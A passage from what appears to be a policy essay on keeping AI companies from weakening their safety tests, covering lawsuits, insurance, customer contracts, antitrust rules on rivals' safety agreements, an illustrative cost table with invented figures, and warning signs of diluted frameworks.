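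The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of a million misled users were counted that way, it would be $5 billion. A court order may matter more than the money, since it could set safety requirements that OpenAI can't revise by itself. None of the voluntary frameworks has such requirements.

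A company can avoid deception claims by promising less, but not negligence or nuisance claims, which depend on what it did. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 includes both kinds and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. The two state cases began with a visible attack and with identifiable victims, so neither shows how a court would treat a skipped test that had not yet hurt anyone.

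### Insurers and large customers

An insurer has a reason to check safeguards before they fail, because if it passes a dangerous product to win business, it pays the claims. That makes it a better checker than an auditor whose client pays for the report.

This works for losses that happen often enough to price, and the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard has begun with those. It works much less well for disasters. An insurer that sells $500 million of cover loses no more in a $1 trillion catastrophe than in a $1 billion accident. It also has no record of past catastrophes to help it judge whether a test makes them less likely.

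Large customers can use contracts to hold an AI company to a fixed version of its safety framework, which insurers and state laws currently don't do. A bank that spends $50 million a year on a model could name a dated version of the framework in its contract, require notice of any change, and reserve the right to leave with a refund if the company drops a test. The company could still rewrite its framework, but it couldn't change the contract without the bank's agreement. The bank would have a reason to object and a forum to do it in, quite possibly arbitration.

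But the bank will protect itself first. It cares whether the model leaks account details and has little reason to pay extra so that a stranger can't use the same model to make a weapon. Government buyers are the most promising exception, because they are supposed to act for people outside the contract. Most of these contracts are private, so nobody can count how many contain such terms. Small customers will usually have to accept whatever the AI company offers.

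### When rivals agree on a floor

Companies could also all agree not to weaken a test. In the United States, such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

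A company that decides on its own to keep a test has no agreement to defend under antitrust law. A shared technical standard for running the test would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone's safeguards are ready is much riskier, because it limits output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, and also a hard antitrust case.

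Uncertainty about antitrust law alone can deter companies from cooperating. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. An older statute softens the antitrust rules for joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output.

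The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), proposed by two senators in July, would create an exemption letting companies share information about listed dangers, such as weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce those dangers, provided they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and had no other substantial purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

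The bill would seem to permit an agreement that nobody releases a model before it passes a certain test, but it doesn't require one. A company that would rather skip the test could refuse to join, or join and later leave, and the others would then have to compete with a company that skips it.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration described a bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The July bill is narrower, and Just Security's contributors, who helped to shape it, defend its safeguards. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption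 to defense bill*). None of these exemptions had become law by early December.

The critics have a point that rivals can use a common standard to avoid competing to do better. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The July bill would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so the public couldn't tell whether an agreement set a minimum standard or kept companies from exceeding one. Publishing a summary of each agreed restriction, without the security details, would be an easy improvement.

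### A rival skips the test

Suppose an AI company with $40 billion in yearly revenue runs a three-week test for biological misuse before each release (all figures are invented). The test costs $6 million and lowers the chance of a $4 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which reduces the expected damage by $40 million. The company would bear a fifth of the damage, so its own expected saving is $8 million. It keeps running the test as long as its main rival does. Any lead it gained by skipping the test would last only until the rival skipped it too.

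Then the rival skips the test and releases its model three weeks early. Keeping the test now costs the company another $14 million in lost sales, for a total of $20 million.

| Rules in force | Cost of keeping the test | Expected cost of dropping it | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | $20m | $8m | Drop |
| Legal floor, certain fine of $3 million | $20m | $11m | Drop |
| Legal floor, 2% chance of a $1.2 billion fine | $20m | $32m | Keep |
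| Liability, no insurance | $20m | $24m | Keep |
| Liability, insurance at a flat price | $20m | $8m | Drop |
| Liability, insurance price depends on the test | $20m | $24m | Keep |

If publication is the only requirement, the company amends its framework to drop the test and explains that its other tests provide similar information. It saves $12 million and breaks no law. It would keep the test only if it expected to lose more than that in business by announcing the change. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the company could drop the test without an amendment.

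A legal floor binds the rival too, so neither company has to fall behind. But a company that broke the law would still save the $6 million and gain a three-week lead worth $14 million, so the expected fine has to exceed that combined gain. New York's maximum of $3 million would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it, while a 2% chance of Europe's maximum would be more than enough. A company deterred from skipping the test might still run it badly, so a floor also needs an assessor the company doesn't control.

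The liability rows assume that outsiders would recover half of their losses in court. Dropping the test then adds $16 million in expected damages to the company's own $8 million. If outsiders recovered only 30%, the total would fall from $24 million to $17.6 million and the company would drop the test.

Insurance can destroy or preserve this incentive. If the insurer covers all the damages at a flat price, the company again has only its own $8 million at stake. If the insurer charges $16 million more for an untested model, the company still runs the test. But if cover is limited to $500 million, skipping the test would cost the insurer only $5 million on average, which might not pay for a proper check. The company would then have to take the uninsured damages into account itself.

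### Signs of watering down

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a test or an auditor, so a single change proves little. Several changes in the same direction, soon after a rival made similar ones, would be much harder to explain innocently.

| Warning sign | Where it would show |
|---|---|
| A threshold rises, or a number becomes a judgement | The old and new frameworks side by side, with the published justification |
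| A named test disappears | The company's reports on two successive models |
| An auditor leaves soon after a harsh report | Statements from the board committee or the auditor |
| An audit covers fewer models or documents | The scope statement in the certificate or report |
| Outside testers get less time or a poorer model | The testers' own reports |
| Redactions grow | The descriptions of redactions that California and New York require |
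| A company knows of far more incidents than it discloses | Court filings and whistleblowers' reports |
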